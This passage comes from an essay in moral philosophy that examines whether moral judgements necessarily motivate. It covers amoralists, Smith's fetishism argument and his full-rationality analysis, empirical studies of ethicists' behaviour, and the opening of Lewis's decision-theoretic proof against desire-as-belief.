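This fits the burglar but not every amoralist. Suppose Patrick, an amoralist, works out from premises about suffering that eating shellfish is wrong, although nearly everyone he knows thinks it is fine. He can't be reporting what other people call "wrong". Brink made this kind of objection, pointing out that an amoralist can be indifferent to what he *himself* takes to be moral considerations.

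In *The Moral Problem*, Smith defends a version of the reply that does not depend on what other people think. He imagines someone blind from birth who has a device that lets him apply colour words as reliably as a sighted person. Some philosophers would say that he has mastered the words, while others would say that full mastery requires being able to have the relevant visual experiences under suitable conditions. Both sides accept that he is reliable, so his reliability can't settle the dispute. Smith argues that an amoralist's skill in applying "right" and "wrong" similarly cannot show that he makes moral judgements, so internalists can say that he tries to make them and fails.

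The analogy shows that reliable use of a word is not enough to prove Brink's case, but it does less to show that Patrick lacks a concept. Colour words apply to things partly because of how they look, so someone who has never seen anything is plausibly missing something about "red". The two sides disagree about whether moral words are tied to motivation in a similar way. The aid worker is more like a painter who goes blind at sixty than like someone blind from birth, and the painter still knows what "red" means. An internalist could allow for her by requiring only that a person's moral judgements have moved them at some time, but that is a weaker form of internalism. Svavarsdóttir adds that the inverted-commas reading is not the most natural way to understand a moral cynic, and that nobody should prefer it without independent grounds for thinking genuine indifference impossible.

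### Why most people are moved

Most people are more like the donor than like Patrick, and externalists have to explain why. Brink appeals to sympathy. If sympathy is as deep and widespread as Hume thought, most people will have some desire to do what they think morality requires, so their motivation will be predictable without being necessary. Peter Railton says people generally want to be able to justify their choices from a more impartial standpoint. He also thinks ordinary motives play a role, and says that anyone who wants people to take morality seriously should ask how to change the way people live so that acting morally serves the ends they already have.

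Sympathy can explain why the donor gives, but it is less able to explain why her motivation *follows* her judgement. Her pity for hungry people need not fade when she decides that the money should go to her mother's care. Sympathy can also conflict with duty, as when a magistrate thinks she ought to fine a likeable man with three children. Railton's appeal to a concern for justification does better, since what a person thinks she could justify will change with what she thinks is right. Svavarsdóttir proposes a desire that follows judgement more closely still. On her account, morally committed people have a desire to be moral, which is directed at whatever they conceive of as morally required or valuable.

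Skorupski doesn't see why a difference in motivation has to be explained by a desire. A driver who is low on petrol thinks that he should stop at the next station. He might stop, or he might drive past and swear. Tiredness could explain the difference, so we need not suppose that he has a desire to do what he has most reason to do in one case and lacks it in the other. Moral beliefs might likewise motivate by themselves quite often, and sometimes fail to. Russ Shafer-Landau holds a view of this sort, which makes him both an externalist and an anti-Humean. Svavarsdóttir agrees about the driver. But a desire affects what a person notices and feels as well as what she does, and Svavarsdóttir thinks that some differences between people form a pattern that only a difference in desire explains well. She offers this as a working hypothesis, which is about as much as the example of Patrick can support.

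### Smith's charge of fetishism

The dispute over the amoralist tends to end in stalemate, so Smith turned to how motivation changes when moral judgement changes. Suppose a woman has always voted for the libertarian party and thought it right to do so. During a long argument, a friend convinces her that she ought to vote for the social democrats. If she is good and strong-willed, she will now have some motivation to vote for them.

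1. In a good and strong-willed person, a change of moral judgement reliably brings a change of motivation.
2. If externalism is true, the judgement itself does not account for this, so something in what the person wants must account for it.
3. Her existing desires for particular things, such as lower taxes, can't do so, because they would have kept her voting as before. Only a desire to do right as such can.
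4. Good people are not like that. They care about honesty, fairness and their friends' welfare directly, and not merely as ways of doing right.
5. So externalists give a false account of good people.

The third step relies on an ambiguity that Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains with an example of Quine's. A man who says "I want a sloop" may want some sloop or other, or he may want one particular sloop. Similarly, a woman who wants to do what is right may want to do whatever is right under that description, which philosophers call a desire *de dicto*. Or she may want to do particular things that are in fact right, such as keeping her word, which is a desire *de re*. Lillehammer adds that the desire Smith has in mind must cover every right act. Someone who wanted only to do *some* right thing could satisfy that desire permanently by helping one old man across the road.

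Smith supports the fourth step with an argument from Bernard Williams. A man can save only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. Williams says that if the man saves her both because she is his wife and because morality permits a husband to save his wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". Smith thinks externalists have to attribute a similar extra thought to the good person. Her friends' welfare would matter to her only because promoting it is right, which Smith calls "a fetish or moral vice".

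Internalists can explain the voter's new motivation more easily. They hold that her new judgement by itself gives her a desire to vote for the social democrats, either always or, as in Smith's practicality requirement, unless she is practically irrational.

### Which people are good and strong-willed?

The first step sounds like a platitude, and Lillehammer suggests that it may be one simply because people call someone good and strong-willed only if her motives follow her judgements, just as they call someone punctual only if he turns up on time. Why punctual people turn up on time is a separate question, and the answer probably differs from person to person. Smith will want to know what makes the motives follow, but Lillehammer replies that nobody can work this out by reflection alone, or learn much about it from the practicality requirement.

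The step also covers a wider range of people than Smith's examples suggest. Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, distinguishes two kinds of person who might count as good. The first can tell which features make acts right, and those features move her. She may be wrong about whether a particular charity helps anyone, but she does not need to change her mind about whether helping people matters. The second does whatever she judges right, and her judgements may be badly mistaken. Only the second has the fundamental changes of mind that an externalist would need to explain. Smith has accepted that he means the second kind, and he came to prefer calling her a "moralist".

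This weakens the argument more than it might appear to. An admirable person plausibly cares directly about her friends and about fairness, so the fourth step holds for people of Strandberg's first kind. It is much less clear that the step holds for a moralist, whose fundamental values may change completely between one election and the next. We might expect her to have a desire to do whatever is right.

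### Other ways to explain the change

People often change their minds about what is right without changing their basic values. Strandberg describes someone who thinks it right not to give money to beggars in the town centre, because she believes they will spend it on drugs. She learns that they won't, decides that she ought to give, and wants to give. She wanted to help people in need all along, and only her view of what would help them changed. Her desire is for something she thinks makes acts right, and it need not involve the concept of rightness.

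Strandberg then considers a harder version of the example. Suppose she used to think that acts are right if they help people look after themselves, but after some reflection she decides that what matters is meeting their needs. If she already had some desire to meet people's needs, the change in her moral view can activate that desire. He thinks this is common, since a person who gives up egoism for a more generous outlook usually had some unselfish inclinations beforehand. But it can't be true of everybody, and the new motivation of a convert who had no desire that fit her new principle still needs a different explanation.

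David Copp suggested in 1997 that a good person might be disposed to form an immediate desire to do whatever she comes to believe is right. The convert would then want to meet people's needs for its own sake, without deriving that desire from a prior desire to do right as such. James Dreier (2000) proposed that the good person has a second-order desire to come to want the things that are right. On both proposals, she comes to want things not merely as a means to doing right. A critic could still repeat the charge against Dreier's second-order desire, since it involves the thought of rightness, but Copp's proposal avoids this because a disposition to acquire desires need not itself be a desire.

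Lillehammer makes a similar point about causation. Externalists can accept that a moral belief sometimes causes a desire directly, while denying that it must do so or that it is always irrational when it doesn't. Even a strict Humean such as Sinhababu can probably accept direct causation, since he restricts only how people *reason* to new desires. If so, the third step of Smith's argument is false. Externalists cannot guarantee that the process will occur in everyone, but they never claimed that it would.

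### Is it a vice to want to do right as such?

Even if good people have the desire Smith objects to, they can have other desires too. Svavarsdóttir's good person wants to be moral and also cares about her friends, and when a friend needs comfort she usually responds to him directly, without telling herself that it is the right thing to do. Her desire to be moral matters mainly when she changes her mind about what is right, because it helps turn the new judgement into a new desire. That new desire may then become independent of the desire to be moral. For example, a man might start visiting his elderly neighbour because he thinks he should, and a year later be going because he likes her.

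Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, points out that Williams's husband thinks both that it's his wife and that saving her is permitted, whereas Smith's fetishist has only the thought about morality. The husband's love might have been enough to get him into the water, with the thought about permission as an extra check. Sometimes he ought to make that check, for example if he could reach his wife only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children. Carbonell also points out that the husband has not changed his mind about anything, so we can learn little from his case about people who have.

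Lillehammer describes people who act well because of a general desire to do right. A woman who is tired of her husband meets a charming man at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, but just now she doesn't care about them, and she goes home alone only because she doesn't want to do wrong. In another case, a father learns that his son is a murderer who will get away with it unless the father goes to the police, in which case the son will be executed. The father thinks he ought to go, and he does. It would be strange to insist that a good man in his position must want, for its own sake, to send his son to his death. Neither case seems to involve a fetish, though critics can say that the wife would be better still if she cared about her husband that evening.

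Moral uncertainty provides a better defence of the desire to do what is right, because it can arise without any lack of affection. Suppose the guest is half sure that eating the lamb stew would be gravely wrong. She knows all she needs to about what sheep feel, and is unsure only how much it matters. She decides to spend some evenings reading moral philosophy before Sunday. Concern for sheep does not fully explain this, since she doesn't know how much concern they merit. The natural explanation is that she wants to do the right thing and doesn't yet know what it is. Ron Aboodi argues in "One Thought Too Few" that in some situations like this the most virtuous response is to inquire for an explicitly moral purpose, so lacking the motive would be a failing. Jonas Olson defended such desires against Smith in 2002, and Carbonell gives them the role of regulating a person's other motives.

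The discussion has since moved beyond externalism to what makes an act praiseworthy. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, traces one answer to Kant, who gave credit for acts done because they are right. Most recent writers instead give credit for responding to the features that make an act right. Zoë Johnson King objects that someone moved only by such a feature, with no concern for whether it makes his act right, does the right thing by accident. For example, a doctor who is moved only by his dislike of seeing distress will comfort his patients, but he will also lie to them about their test results.

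*Why De Dicto Desires Are Fetishistic (2021)* still defends the charge of fetishism. It argues that rightness itself is not a worthwhile goal, so people who are moved by it even partly are fetishists. A defender of this view could say that the guest with the stew wants to find out whether the sheep's suffering matters, and is not interested in some further property called rightness. That may describe her better. But "matters" is a moral or at least an evaluative word here, so she is still moved by a concern that she can state only in moral or evaluative terms, which is all the externalist's explanation requires.

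The paper takes its definition of a fetish from Wallace, whose complaint is different. He agrees with Svavarsdóttir that good people can have a desire to be moral, but thinks her account makes it look like a taste for clams, which some people happen to have and others don't. On his view, virtuous people see the rightness of an act as counting in favour of doing it, and so see their desire as a fitting response. If nothing shows that they are correct, morality might be a collective fetish, an investment of interest in something that doesn't deserve it. Svavarsdóttir replies that a desire can be psychologically contingent and still be one that people ought to have. This answers the charge that externalism makes the desire arbitrary, but leaves open whether people ought to have it, which she says an account of moral psychology shouldn't be expected to settle.

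### Does Smith's own account escape?

On Smith's account, when a rational person forms a belief about what she would want if fully rational, her desires tend to come into line with it. The voter therefore comes to want to vote for the social democrats without first wanting to be coherent or to do right. Smith's account avoids the fetish by appealing to a disposition that produces desires but is not itself a desire. Copp's externalist appeals to the same sort of disposition. The two views differ over whether someone who lacks the disposition is irrational, and the fetishism argument doesn't address that. Strandberg reports that Alexander Miller goes further and argues that Smith's account fails to give good people the direct concerns Smith says they have.

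Lillehammer turns the charge of fetishism against Smith in another way. The practicality requirement makes it irrational not to be moved by one's moral judgement, however terrible the judgement is. Suppose a man comes to think that morality forbids an abortion even where mother and child will otherwise both die, and finds that he has no inclination to enforce this. His lack of inclination seems to make him a better person, and does not obviously make him less rational. Someone who was motivated by all his moral judgements, whatever their content, would be a fetishist of a different kind. Lillehammer prefers a weaker principle, on which it is irrational to be unmoved only if one has a normative reason to do what one judges right. Good people do have such reasons, so the principle explains their reliability as well as Smith's does, without implying anything about Patrick.

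Smith can soften this objection. In his later work, he describes the requirement as "wide-scope", meaning that it forbids a combination of states without specifying which of them to change. The man who opposes the abortion can therefore satisfy it by giving up his belief. The requirement still implies that he would be more coherent if he kept his belief and wanted to act on it, but coherence is not the only virtue, and a fanatic may be highly coherent. Lillehammer's case therefore doesn't refute the requirement, but it does show that a person can meet it without being good. This makes facts about how good people are motivated doubtful evidence for or against the requirement.

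### Does behaviour follow judgement?

Both sides assume that motivation follows judgement fairly reliably in at least some people. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust studied people whose work involves making moral judgements. They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments in the United States. They asked about opinions and conduct on eight issues, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat and answering students' emails, and checked some answers against direct evidence of what people did.

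Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not significantly different from the other groups. The ethicists did not behave unequivocally better than both other groups on any issue. Overall, their conduct matched their opinions no more closely than the other groups' did, though the match was the strongest of the three groups for voting and the weakest for charity. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. Vegetarianism was an exception, as the ethicists held stricter views and reported eating accordingly.

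These surveys compare groups at one time, but Smith's claim is about what happens when a person changes her mind. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer came closer to testing that claim in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or, as a control, charitable giving. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and attended a fifty-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, against 29 per cent of the control group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the control group.

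In a follow-up by the same three researchers, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), all 730 students studied the topic. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. Receipts for 113 of them showed that meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of the larger purchases, while its share did not change in a comparison group of 226 other students. This comparison was weaker than the first because the researchers had not assigned students to the two groups.

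So teaching people a moral argument can modestly change what they buy. The figures are group averages, so they don't show that the students who changed their minds were the same students who changed what they ate. Some may have avoided meat because the material disgusted them. Even a perfect match between judgement and behaviour would not favour either side, since internalists and externalists both expect most people's motives to follow their judgements. A poor match would not refute internalism either, because internalists claim only that a moral judgement brings some inclination to act on it. An ethicist who thinks it wrong to eat beef and orders it anyway may still have had some inclination to choose the lentils.

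Smith's first step concerns only good and strong-willed people, and the researchers did not select the professors or students for those traits. If a student counts as weak-willed just because she keeps buying burgers after coming to think that eating meat is wrong, no purchase record could count against the step. Researchers would need separate evidence of a strong will, such as whether she keeps her other resolutions. They could then compare strong-willed and weak-willed students who had come to think that eating meat was wrong, to see whether the strong-willed ones cut down more. That would test how reliably motivation follows a change in moral judgement in strong-willed people, but an externalist could accept either result.

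## Smith's solution: moral beliefs as beliefs about what we would want if fully rational

Non-cognitivists, externalists and anti-Humeans each give up one of the three claims, but Smith keeps them all. He holds that the donor's judgement is a belief, that it would be irrational for her to have this belief and not want to give, and that her desire to give is a separate state. Most beliefs do not make it irrational to lack a particular desire, so he has to explain why this one does. His answer in *The Moral Problem* is that the donor's belief is partly about herself. She believes that if she were fully rational, she would want herself to give.

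### What a fully rational person would want

Smith begins with normative reasons in general. On his analysis, the donor has a normative reason to give if and only if, were she fully rational, she would want herself to give in her actual circumstances. To believe that she has such a reason is to believe that she would want this. He adapts the idea from Williams, who also tied a person's reasons to what she would want after sound reflection. Full rationality has three conditions.

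1. *No false beliefs.* Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink from a glass that actually contains petrol. He wants to drink what is in the glass but has no reason to, because he would lose the desire if he knew what it was.
2. *No relevant ignorance.* In *Reason and Desire*, Smith describes the reverse case. A man wants to buy a Picasso and doesn't realise that the painting in front of him is one. He has a reason to buy it, although he has no desire to.
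3. *A maximally coherent and unified set of desires.* Suppose the donor wants hungry people on one side of a river to eat but is indifferent to equally hungry people on the other side, and can't point to any difference that matters to her. A general desire that hungry people eat would make better sense of the desire she already has.

The third condition also applies to feelings. Williams thought that sound reflection includes vividly imagining how things would be. In his 2024 reassessment, Smith treats this as another kind of coherence. If the donor is pleased when she pictures a village with enough food, but has no tendency to do anything she thinks would bring it about, her feelings do not cohere with her motives.

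Derek Parfit criticised the demand for unity in *On What Matters* (2011). Smith replies that Parfit shows at most that some desires are exempt from it. That seems right, since nobody needs a principle to explain why she prefers tea to coffee. A more serious worry is that the donor could also unify her desires by ceasing to care about either side of the river. Smith thinks that fully rational people would nevertheless all want the same things, but his analysis does not depend on this being true, because it is about what the donor believes, and she could believe this even if it were false.

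Smith adds a restriction on content to get from reasons to rightness. In the 1994 version, an act is right if it is of a recognisably moral kind and we would want ourselves to do it in the circumstances if we were fully rational. He takes the moral kind to be fixed, rather vaguely, by commonplaces about what morality is concerned with, such as people's flourishing and their being treated with equal concern and respect. The donor may think she has a reason to buy a new boiler because she would want to be warm if she were fully rational. This belief has the same form as her belief about famine relief, but it isn't a moral belief because heating her own house isn't an act of the moral kind.

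### An adviser, not an example

The words "want herself to give" are easy to misread. In "Internal Reasons" (1995), Smith borrows a case from Gary Watson in which a squash player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet. If he were fully rational, he would not be angry, and he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But if he walks over in his actual state, he may well lose control and hit the man, so he has reason to smile from a distance and leave instead.

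So the player should do what his fully rational self would want him to do in his actual circumstances. In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith calls this the "advice model" and rejects the "example model", on which the player should copy his fully rational self. The fully rational self takes the player's temper into account when advising him, although he does not share it.

In Smith's more recent example, a man cares only about getting as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, and an apple would be better for him in the long run than a chocolate. His fully rational self would eat the apple. The actual man is so tempted by the chocolate that he could resist it only by pinching himself hard. If the pain of the pinch would outweigh the benefit of choosing the apple, his fully rational self would want him to eat the chocolate.

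The distinction also matters for the donor. Her ideal self, being perfectly steady, might send money every month without any special arrangement, but if the donor knows that by March she will be looking at boilers again, she has a reason to set up an automatic payment.

Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, defends the example model and thinks it can handle Smith's cases. He also argues that if Smith's model is about advice, it is no longer a form of reasons internalism, because reasons internalism is supposed to connect a person's reasons with what could motivate her, and advice is not motivation. If the model is about motivation, Johnson argues, it is no different from the example model. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies that the adviser's wishes depend so heavily on the actual person's psychology that they could ground only internal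 reasons.

This dispute matters more for Williams's thesis than for the moral problem. Smith's solution requires only that the squash player is irrational if he *believes* that his calmer self would want him to leave but does not want to leave. That could be true whether or not the advice itself would move him.

### From the belief to the desire

The donor's case now goes as follows.

1. The donor believes that it is right for her to give.
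2. So she believes that she has a normative reason to give, one with moral content.
3. So she believes that if she were fully rational, she would want herself to give in her present circumstances.
4. If she has this belief and does not want to give, her mind is less coherent than it would be if she had the belief and wanted to give.
5. So if she is practically rational, she wants to give.

The first three lines unpack what she believes, and the last is the practicality requirement applied to her. The fourth contains the substantive claim, which Smith took some time to settle on. He now thinks an explanation he gave in "Internal Reasons" of how beliefs about reasons produce desires was "completely wrong", and he replaced it with the appeal to coherence.

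The donor's belief is about a matter of fact, so her brother can dispute it by arguing that a fully rational person in her position would want to look after her family first. The belief also gives her a rational ground for wanting to give. But it is not itself a desire to give, and she could hold it without having one. When she rings the bank, her desire and her belief about what the payment will achieve move her, as the Humean theory requires. The connection between her moral belief and her desire is therefore rational, not logical, so the three claims do not contradict each other.

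Smith can also explain why the belief about the antibiotic has no such effect. It is about what cures an infection, not what anyone would want. A woman indifferent to her health would be in the donor's position if she also came to believe that she would want herself to take the drug if she were fully rational.

On this analysis, "other things being equal" means that the donor's desires respond to her beliefs about reasons as a rational person's would. In work with Jeanette Kennett, Smith distinguishes two ways they can fail to do so, weakness and compulsion. A weak-willed person can bring her desires into line with her beliefs about reasons but does not, whereas a compulsive person cannot. The depressed donor may have temporarily lost the ability to do this. If so, her state of mind is incoherent by her own standards, but it would be unfair to blame her for it.

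Smith and Kennett argue that a weak-willed person can recover without already wanting to be rational. Suppose the donor's wish to give is fading as she looks through a boiler catalogue. She might find herself remembering the film of the empty granary, and this might revive the wish. On their account, she has the thought because she tends towards coherence, not in order to satisfy a further desire.

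### Is it incoherent not to want to give?

In a symposium on the book, David Brink, David Copp and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord all questioned the argument. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, objects to two claims on which he says the theory rests. He rejects as false the view that we have reason to do what we would want to do if we were fully rational, and he thinks Smith fails to defend the practicality requirement. Smith (2004), in his reply *In Defence of The Moral Problem*, first published in 1997, acknowledges that the critics broadly agree on several points. Among other things, they want a fuller account of what a fully rational person is like and of how a belief about such a person could rationally produce a desire.

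Copp's and Sayre-McCord's doubts are most pressing at the fourth line of the argument. The donor's belief is about a hypothetical person, and it is usually coherent not to want what one would want in hypothetical circumstances. She may be certain that she would want a cigarette if she smoked, but this gives her no reason to want one now.

Smith answers by comparing two states of mind. In both, the donor believes that she would want to give if her desires were fully informed, coherent and unified, but she wants to give only in the first. Smith thinks the first is plainly more coherent. The comparison with smoking fails because becoming fully rational would correct faults in her present desires, whereas becoming a smoker would not. If she believes that she would want to give once those faults were gone, then she believes that one of them is the reason she doesn't want to give now.

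This is a good answer to the smoking example, but it does not quite prove the fourth line. The donor could accept that her desires are faulty, just as a man can accept that his handwriting would be neater if he took more care. Her belief about her shortcomings would then be accurate, and holding it would not be a further fault. Adding one desire from an ideal set also may not make a faulty set more coherent. A single-minded miser who acquired one generous wish might be more divided than before. Smith can reply that he is claiming only a gain in coherence between this belief and this desire, which might reduce coherence elsewhere. But then the donor's overall state of mind may not improve.

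Smith (2024) mentions another way to support the step. In *Normativity* (2008), Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that desires, like beliefs, can be correct or incorrect. The belief that the village has food is correct if the village has food, and an intrinsic desire that the village have food is correct if its having food is desirable. Someone who believes that this is desirable but does not want it is rather like someone who accepts that the evidence proves a claim but does not believe the claim. This view is compatible with the contrast in direction of fit, because the desire would not be incorrect merely because the village had no food. However, it assumes that a desire's correctness depends on whether its object is desirable, which a follower of Hume will not grant.

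Since the requirement is wide-scope, the donor could also restore coherence by giving up her belief that she would want to give if she were fully rational. But that would not usually be rational. If her only ground for denying this is that she doesn't want to give now, she is engaging in wishful thinking. The norms that govern belief, not coherence itself, explain why her desire should normally follow her belief.

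### People who distrust reason

In 1996, Richard Holton raised a different difficulty, using the example of the Muggletonians, a seventeenth-century English sect who thought that reason came from the Devil and that following it would lead them to blaspheme. By their own account, then, they would want to blaspheme if they were fully rational, but they did not value blasphemy or think they ought to blaspheme.

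John Bigelow and Smith answered that this takes too narrow a view of full rationality. In the sense the analysis requires, a fully rational person does what she has reason to do. The Muggletonians thought they had no reason to blaspheme, so they did not believe that a fully rational person, in this sense, would want to.

This deals with the Muggletonians but makes the analysis less informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) points out that if "fully rational" means only "motivated by all one's reasons", then the claim that reasons would motivate a fully rational person is trivially true and doesn't limit what can count as a reason. Star reports that Smith admits some circularity but thinks it harmless, because people's understanding of what is rational and of what they have reason to do can develop together.

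Circularity may be harmless in an account of how the two ideas are related, but the derivation needs more than that. If full rationality means being informed and coherent, the fourth line has definite content, but a Muggletonian could accept that a coherent version of himself would want to blaspheme and still see nothing wrong with his not wanting to. If full rationality means responding to reasons, it is much easier to agree that the donor is irrational by her own standards, but a philosopher who thinks reasons have nothing to do with idealised desires could agree too. The most convincing part of Smith's argument may therefore be the claim that it is irrational to believe one has a reason to do something and have no inclination to do it, which does not depend on his analysis of reasons.

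### A doctor who lacks information

Jackson (2024), in *The Moral Problem: A Correction to the Key Thought*, accepts much of Smith's approach but objects to the requirement of full information. In the paper's example, a doctor, Jane, is treating John for a disease that is serious but not life-threatening. She knows that one of two drugs, A and C, would cure him completely and that the other would kill him, and she rightly gives each a 50 per cent chance of being the cure. Drug B would very probably cure him partially. Drug A is in fact the cure, but Jane has no time to find out more.

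If Jane ought to give drug B, as Jackson thinks, then Smith's analysis wrongly implies that drug A is right, because a fully informed Jane would know that drug A is the cure and would want the actual Jane to give it. If she ought to give drug A instead, Smith cannot easily explain why a conscientious doctor would give drug B, since such a doctor is sure that her fully rational self would want her to give one of the other two drugs.

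The advice model does not solve this problem. The squash player's temper makes it dangerous for him to approach his opponent, and his adviser takes this into account. But Jane's ignorance does not make drug A any more dangerous to John, so a fully informed adviser would still want her to give it to him.

Smith has another way to handle this case. In a note to his 2024 paper, he distinguishes objective reasons, which depend on all the facts, from subjective reasons, which also depend on what the agent expects. Suppose that a fully informed Jane would give a complete cure a value of 10, a partial cure 8, and John's death −1,000. The actual Jane can weight these values by how likely she thinks each outcome is. Drugs A and C each have an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1,000) = −495. If drug B is nearly certain to produce a partial cure, its expected value is about 8. It therefore makes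 sense for her to want most of all to give drug B.

This seems to explain her motivation. But the beliefs that make it rational for her to want to give drug B are about how strongly her ideal self would want various outcomes, not about which drug her ideal self would want her to give, so Smith's formula needs to be revised. Jackson also thinks we should not simply distinguish two senses of "ought", because then people who say Jane ought to give drug A would not really disagree with people who say she ought to give drug B. He recommends dropping the requirement of full information and doubts that Smith would lose anything important. Smith would lose Williams's explanation of why the thirsty man has no reason to drink the petrol, but he would keep the link between belief and desire, which depends on coherence.

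### Are moral judgements about reasons?

The second line of the donor's argument is that if she believes it is right to give, she believes she has a reason to give. Foot denied this connection, as did Brink in the symposium. If they are right, Smith's argument fails before the question of coherence arises.

In *The Incoherence Argument*, Smith (2004) replies to several problems that Russ Shafer-Landau had raised for the derivation. Smith makes clear that the reason is *pro tanto*, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it. The donor can therefore think that giving is right but that she has a stronger reason to mend her roof and should do that instead. To meet the practicality requirement, she then needs only some desire to give. This makes the second line easier to accept, but it does not answer Foot, whose callous man thinks he has no reason to give at all.

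Smith's positive argument in *The Moral Problem* starts from what we expect of people. Moral requirements apply to rational agents as such, and we expect people to do what morality requires of them. He infers that people's rationality alone must justify this expectation, which it could do only if moral requirements were requirements of reason. But "expect" is ambiguous. A teacher who expects her pupils to arrive by nine may be predicting that they will, or insisting on it while knowing that half of them will be late. An externalist can insist that people do what is right without thinking that reason alone would lead them to do it. He can also predict that most of them will, as Brink does by appealing to sympathy. Skorupski's argument about blame supports Smith better, since it implies that nobody can reasonably blame the callous man unless he had a reason to give.

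In 1994, Smith thought that philosophers who analysed moral concepts differently from him had misunderstood concepts they themselves used. He now allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more varied than he had supposed. For him, the important point is that his moral concepts are available to anyone who grasps the basic structure of the world, whether or not everyone uses them. This makes his position easier to defend, but it weakens his solution to the original puzzle. If the donor uses "ought" as Foot does, her belief is not about what she would want if she were fully rational, so Smith's argument does not explain why she came to want to give.

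Gert (2024), in *Moral Reasons and the Moral Problem*, describes another change in Smith's view. In 1994, Smith held that moral requirements always provide reasons that bear on what it is rational to do. He now holds that they are what reason requires once everything is taken into account. This makes the practicality requirement stricter. If the donor thinks that giving is obligatory in the newer sense, she is coherent only if her desire to give is stronger than her desire to buy the boiler. Many people who think that they ought to give more to charity would be irrational by this standard.

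### Is Smith still a Humean?

Smith's account allows a belief to produce a desire without an earlier desire. This conflicts with Sinhababu's principle about reasoning, and it would have surprised Hume, who thought that a desire could be unreasonable only because of a false belief. Smith accepts this departure from Hume because he follows him only on which states move people to act, not on whether reason can criticise desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he calls his view of normative reasons an "Anti-Humean theory".

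In *Reason and Desire*, Smith showed that even Humeans need to let reason criticise desires in ways Hume did not. Suppose the art collector now knows that the painting in front of him is a Picasso. He still wants to buy a Picasso, but he has no desire to buy this one, and nothing else he wants counts against buying it. None of his beliefs is false, yet he seems irrational. To explain why, we need a norm that someone who wants an end should also want what he believes to be the means to it. Smith takes this to be a norm of practical reason in its own right, since it governs how desires should respond to other desires and beliefs, not which beliefs to have.

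Once we accept one such norm, it is harder to reject Smith's simply because it applies to desires. But Humeans think it matters that the collector already wants a Picasso, whereas the donor may start with only a belief. A Humean can accept the first norm and still deny that any norm leads from beliefs alone to a desire.

A Humean might also say that the donor's belief moves her only because she wants to be coherent. Smith has a good reply. The woman can work out from the train strike that her sister will be late without a desire to be logical, and the collector can come to want to buy the painting without a desire to be efficient. If he needed that desire, he would also need some way of getting from it to wanting the painting, and we could ask whether that step required yet another desire. So everyone has to accept that people have dispositions to form new attitudes from old ones, and that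 these dispositions are not themselves desires.

Sinhababu can accept this and say that people are disposed to pass from ends to means, but not from beliefs about their rational selves to new desires. Smith's argument from coherence can't refute this, because it shows at most that people would be more coherent if they had the second disposition. Whether they have it is a question about human psychology.

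## Could a desire be a belief about what is good? Lewis's argument from decision theory

Smith treats the donor's belief and her desire as distinct and holds that reason connects them. A bolder anti-Humean could claim that her desire to give is nothing more than her belief that giving would be good. David Lewis argued against this view using decision theory, which describes mathematically how a rational person's choices depend on what she believes and how much she wants various things.

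Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999) opens with your department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and easy to work with. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean will say that your belief has overridden your desires. Lewis replies that you also want to hire the best candidate. This desire is "cold", in that it brings no enthusiasm or pleasure, but nobody claimed that only warm desires move people.

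The anti-Humean can accept this and suggest that the cold desire is the belief that hiring Meane would be good, or that it necessarily accompanies that belief. Lewis treated these as two descriptions of one view, which he called the Desire-as-Belief thesis. On this view, a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes it would be good.

### Putting numbers on belief and desire

Lewis's sequel, *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999), restates Hume's view in terms of credences and values. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. A value is how much a person wants something to be true. Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job. C(A) is a voter's credence that Meane gets it, and V(A) is how much she wants this to happen. C(B|A) is her credence in another proposition, B, supposing that A is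 true. It equals her credence that A and B are both true, divided by her credence in A.

The proof uses two rules about these numbers. The first is that if A could come true in several ways, V(A) is the average of their values, weighted by how likely each is given A. Suppose the voter thinks that Meane, if hired, is as likely to stay quietly in the library as to start feuds. She values the quiet outcome at 0.8 and the feuds at 0.2. Then V(A) is (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5.

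The second rule applies when the voter learns something. She drops the possibilities that the new information excludes and scales up the probabilities of the others, keeping their proportions, until they add up to 1 again. Philosophers call this conditionalisation.

Finally, let Å (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that it would be good if A were true. Lewis simplifies by assuming that things are either good or not good, and by measuring values on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis then says that, for every proposition A and every rational person:

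V(A) = C(Å)

The equation has to remain true as she learns new things, since learning something doesn't make her irrational.

### The proof

Lewis gave a complicated proof in 1988 and a simpler one in 1996, which Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief*. Here is the simpler proof with the steps written out.

1. How much the voter wants A always equals her credence in Å. (This is the thesis.)
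2. Learning that A is true does not change the value she gives A.
3. If she learns that A is true, her credence in Å becomes C(Å|A), so by step 1 this is now the value she gives A.
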